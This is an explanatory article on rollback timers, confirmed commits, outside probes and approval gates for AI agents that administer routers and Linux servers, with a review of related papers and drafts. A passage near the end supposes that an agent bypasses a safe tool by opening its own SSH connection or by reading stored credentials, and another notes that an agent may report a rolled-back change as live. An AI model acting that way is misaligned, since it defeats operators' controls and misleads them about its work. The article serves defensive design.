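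The option `no_commit=True` lets an operator rehearse a risky change by making the tool start a confirmed commit and never confirm it. She could set a five-minute timer, try a new login from her own machine, wait for the router to roll back, and then apply the change again and confirm it. This takes longer and interrupts service twice if the change is bad for users, but it tests both the change and the rollback.

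A third server avoids the old-session problem. Glama's *juniper-junos-mcp* describes a tool that makes a confirmed commit with a five-minute timer, reconnects on a new session, and confirms only if the router responds. The agent can commit only a change it has previewed, using an ID from the preview. If the router's configuration has changed since the preview, the tool rejects the commit. The agent therefore can't substitute another change after a person approves the preview. However, the server doesn't request that approval and leaves it to the program the agent runs in.

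### Who should confirm

Some tools leave the confirmation to the agent. Glama's *vyos_confirm_commit* describes one for VyOS, a router operating system. After making a change with a timer, the agent must call this tool to keep the change. The agent can choose tests that suit the change, such as checking a particular route after editing it. But it can also forget to confirm, as Kumari did without the egg timer, or confirm immediately without testing anything.

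A tool that confirms changes automatically removes the risk that the agent will forget to, and it runs the same check every time. Its weakness is that the check doesn't account for the purpose of the change. The tool sends the same uptime request whether the agent has altered a hostname or rerouted a whole office.

The best evidence of access comes from a probe outside both of them, on a machine that connects the way the administrators do. Juniper's Junos Space platform already does a version of this by verifying the device with a separate callback and recording how long it took. An independent probe takes more work, because someone has to maintain it and give it credentials. If the probe breaks, good changes roll back until someone repairs it, but nobody gets locked out.

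A sensible design combines these. The tool sends the confirming commit only after the outside probe has logged in over a new connection. The agent can run extra tests and cancel the change if one fails, but it can't confirm a change that the probe has rejected. This uses the agent's knowledge of the task while preventing a hasty confirmation from stopping the timer too early.

### How a slow agent loses a good change

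An agent that has to confirm a change itself also needs time between steps for the model to read the last result and write the next request. For example, an agent might make a good change with a one-minute timer and have two tests to run before confirming.

| Step | Duration | Time since the commit |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports that the change is pending | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| The model chooses a test | 13 seconds | 18 seconds |
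| The tool tries a new login | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
| The model reads the result and chooses another test | 13 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The tool checks the routes | 6 seconds | 45 seconds |
| The model decides to confirm | 13 seconds | 58 seconds |
| The confirmation reaches the router | 3 seconds | 61 seconds |

Both tests passed. The agent's only mistake was missing the deadline to confirm the change, which the router undid one second before the confirmation arrived.

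If *m* is the model's delay at each step and *k* the number of tests, the timer *T* must satisfy

*T* > report + tests + (*k* + 1) × *m* + confirm.

Here that is 5 + 14 + 3*m* + 3, or 22 + 3*m* seconds, where *m* is the number of seconds the model takes per step. A one-minute timer works only if the model takes less than about 12.7 seconds per step, while a five-minute timer allows more than 90 seconds. Each additional test adds a delay, so an agent that tests thoroughly is more likely to miss a short deadline than one that confirms without testing.

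Requiring human approval for every tool call makes this worse. In the example, the two tests and the confirmation would each wait for approval while the timer ran. The person should approve the change before the commit, and the agent should then be able to test and confirm it without asking again.

A late confirmation can also mislead the agent. On Junos the confirming command is an ordinary commit, which succeeds even if the draft contains no changes. The agent might therefore see a success message and tell its user that the change is live after it has been rolled back. The tool can prevent this by checking after it confirms that the running configuration matches the intended one.

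junos-mcp avoids the model's delays by confirming within the same tool call, but it meets a different limit. shigechika notes that hosted AI clients allow about 60 seconds per call, which leaves no room to wait three minutes for routes to settle. For long health reports on many routers, junos-mcp gets around the limit with a background job. The agent starts the job, receives an identification number and asks for the result later. The same method would suit a change that needs slow tests, because the server could keep testing and then confirm without the model.

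### When the agent runs on the machine it is changing

A router's rollback timer runs on the router, so nothing that happens to the agent can stop it. An agent that administers the server it runs on has no such separation unless someone provides it.

Suppose the agent runs on a Linux server, uses a model hosted elsewhere and tightens the rules for outgoing traffic. It plans to wait five minutes and restore the old rules if anything has gone wrong. If the new rules block the connection to the model, the agent can't carry out that plan, because each step depends on another reply from the model. The agent's program may still be running normally, waiting for a reply that can't arrive.

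Moving the timer out of the model's plan helps only if it goes far enough.

| Where the timer runs | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| In the model's plan | Losing the connection to the model |
| In the agent's own program | A crash or restart of that program |
| In a background command that the agent started | Restarting the agent's service, since systemd normally ends everything a service has started |
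| In a separate service on the same server | Damage to that service, or an error in the restore job |
| On another machine | Losing the path to the server, unless it has a console |

On most Linux systems, `systemd-run --on-active=5min` followed by a restore command creates a timer that systemd runs separately from the agent. A reboot removes this timer, so if the change might cause a reboot, a job scheduled with `at` is safer because it survives one.

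The agent should cancel the timer in a new step after the change. That step requires another reply from the model, so it shows that the agent can still reach its model. If a single command makes the change and cancels the timer, both happen before the model has to reply again, and the cancellation doesn't show that the connection still works. Neither method shows that the server's owner can log in, so the owner still needs a probe from outside.

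### Two gates that researchers have tested

Other designs try to stop a dangerous action before it happens by checking whether anyone could undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then notify someone |
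| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without approval |

A change qualifies as R1 only if a copy of the old state was saved, whoever made the change can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the new state in the meantime. A lockout fails this test even with a perfect backup, because the agent can't get back in to restore the old state. The scheme places changes to access and credentials in R3, so an agent would have to ask before every edit to its SSH settings.

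That rule is useful, but the published tests provide little evidence about lockouts. Waghmare and Sufi calculated where their gate would have paused in 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none of the tasks involved administering networks. The gate would have paused all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, while a simple rule that asks before every write would have paused 18. The gate would have paused the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible data leak, so they aren't evidence that judging reversibility works better.

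The gate would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, nine times more than the simple rule. People who see that many requests may stop reading them. Because the runs had already happened, the replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

The classes are also hard to apply consistently. Sufi, helped by an AI's suggestions, rated 148 tools and agreed with the scheme's draft labels on 75 of them. Waghmare and Sufi say this is neither an independent check nor a measure of accuracy. They also list revoked access as untested.

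Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a specific way back. Before a call that changes data, it searches a hand-written catalogue for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(step 1, step 2, …).

Suppose one step reverses an action almost perfectly and scores 0.95. Another is a refund with a fee, for which the catalogue gives a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76. The whole sequence gets the lower of the two scores, 0.76. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so it would block this call.

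Kang and colleagues tested a gate that refuses calls, using six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.291 to 0.473, while the strongest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. The gate seems to help agents that make many mistakes and hinder those that make few. The scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented.

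POLAR could also misjudge a self-affecting change. The version that Kang and colleagues tested checks whether an action can be reversed using the state before the action, and doesn't simulate the state after it. If the catalogue lists "delete the rule" as the reverse of "add the rule", a firewall rule that blocks SSH looks easy to undo, even if the agent can no longer connect to delete it. A curator could fix this by adding a condition that the agent must still be able to connect afterwards, but the gate would then need a reliable way to predict that.

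### Designs with less published evidence

A simulated network can make that prediction. An operator can give the simulator the rule "the administrators' machines must be able to reach every router's SSH port" and test a proposed configuration against it before changing the real router. The mistyped filter would fail this test. The Batfish comparison already described is the closest measured result, but it didn't measure lockouts. A simulator that models only traffic won't detect a revoked key, and any simulator can pass a bad change if its copy of the network is out of date.

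*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends several such checks before an agent changes anything, followed by a gradual rollout with automatic rollback. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations, so its recommendations for making changes rest more on established engineering practice than on tests of agents.

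*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, from Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a system already in production. One agent carries out a repair. Another verifies it, monitors the device for a set period and triggers a rollback if the device gets worse. The system also estimates how many services a failed action would affect. If the number is too high, it blocks the action and calls a person. Agents that fail too often lose authority automatically.

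According to the paper, the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents by itself, and every automatic rollback finished within its time limit. The paper gives no counts for these figures, so a reader can't tell how many rollbacks there were. It also doesn't report whether any of them followed a change that cut off management access, which would be the hardest test. The separate verification agent is a good idea for the same reason as an outside probe, provided it connects to the device by its own route.

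Engineers have also proposed having routers report their safeguards to agents. MCP has a few standard labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but none for the length of a rollback timer. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management* (Guanming, 2025) proposes that when an agent's software connects, a device report whether it supports rollback and how many seconds it waits for confirmation (300 in the example). The proposal also defines separate error codes for a failed rollback and an expired confirmation, and recommends a confirmed commit for potentially disruptive changes.

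With this information, the agent's software could refuse to change the management settings of any device that has no rollback timer. But the announcement doesn't enforce anything, and an agent could still make a permanent change using the same proposal's tool for sending commands in configuration mode. The announcement also leaves out who may confirm a change and whether a pending change survives a reboot, which matter as much when the connection has dropped.

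The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that has no official standing. It expired on 19 April 2026. By then Guanming, who works at Huawei, and six colleagues there had submitted a new version under the same title (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025). They submitted it as individuals, without a working group's backing, and it was due to expire on 6 May 2026.

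Two newer drafts are meant to inform research rather than set a standard. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) requires an agent's configuration to pass a syntax check, a permissions check and human review before deployment. The syntax check would accept the mistyped filter, so the outcome would depend on the reviewer. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a valid configuration can still be unsafe, and they leave open how to keep approval from becoming a formality. Engineers from Huawei, Nokia and three telephone companies helped write *Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), so interest extends beyond one manufacturer. Both drafts expire in January 2027.

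### The case against relying on tools

An agent with a general command line can bypass any safe tool. If `push_config` rolls back a change that the agent believes is correct, the agent might open its own SSH connection to the router and commit the change permanently. A context file could forbid this, but the safeguard would then depend again on the agent following written rules.

Limiting an agent's credentials is a better barrier than giving it instructions. The operator can give the safe tool the only account that may commit changes and give the agent's command line a read-only account. The documentation for both independent servers recommends controlling write access through permissions on the router, which apply however the agent connects. The account details also need protection, because the official server keeps passwords or the locations of keys in a file called `devices.json`, and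 an agent that can read that file can log in without the tool. Running the MCP server on another machine, or under another user account, prevents this. None of these measures helps on a Linux server where the agent has full administrator rights, since it can change or remove any safeguard on that machine.

Safe tools also cover only a small part of what operators manage. A company may have a safe tool for its Juniper routers and nothing similar for its older switches, cloud firewall or login server. An agent that works across all of these could learn to expect a rollback that most don't provide.

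Vendors don't need to write a separate tool for every product. For a Linux server, one general wrapper could schedule a restore job before each of the agent's commands and cancel it only after an outside machine has logged in. For many routers, a tool mainly has to switch on the confirmed commit. For other products, written instructions and a tested console are better than nothing. Each tool should also tell the agent whether a rollback timer is running.

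Rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program restore a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it. In all eight tests, this erased the later edit. A method that merged the two versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the earlier one. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

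Leaving the problem to a person is sensible for a document, but when nobody can log in to a router, it is usually better to restore access and recover the lost work afterwards from the router's saved configurations. junos-mcp reduces the risk by keeping the configuration locked until it confirms the change. The exception is `no_commit`, which removes the lock while the timer is still running. A colleague who commits something else then may accidentally confirm the temporary change, so anyone rehearsing a change this way should warn the rest of the team.

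The last objection is that better models may make built-in safeguards unnecessary. Models have improved quickly, and the strongest may soon set a rollback timer every time without a reminder. POLAR's results also suggest that a gate designed for weak agents can hold back strong ones.

A confirmed commit doesn't block any changes, and it adds only a few seconds when a capable agent's change is good, so there is little to gain by removing it. Even an excellent model can work from an outdated network diagram and make a change that looks correct but cuts the connection. A careful agent also needs a tool that supports confirmed commits, and the published code of Juniper's official server has no option for them.
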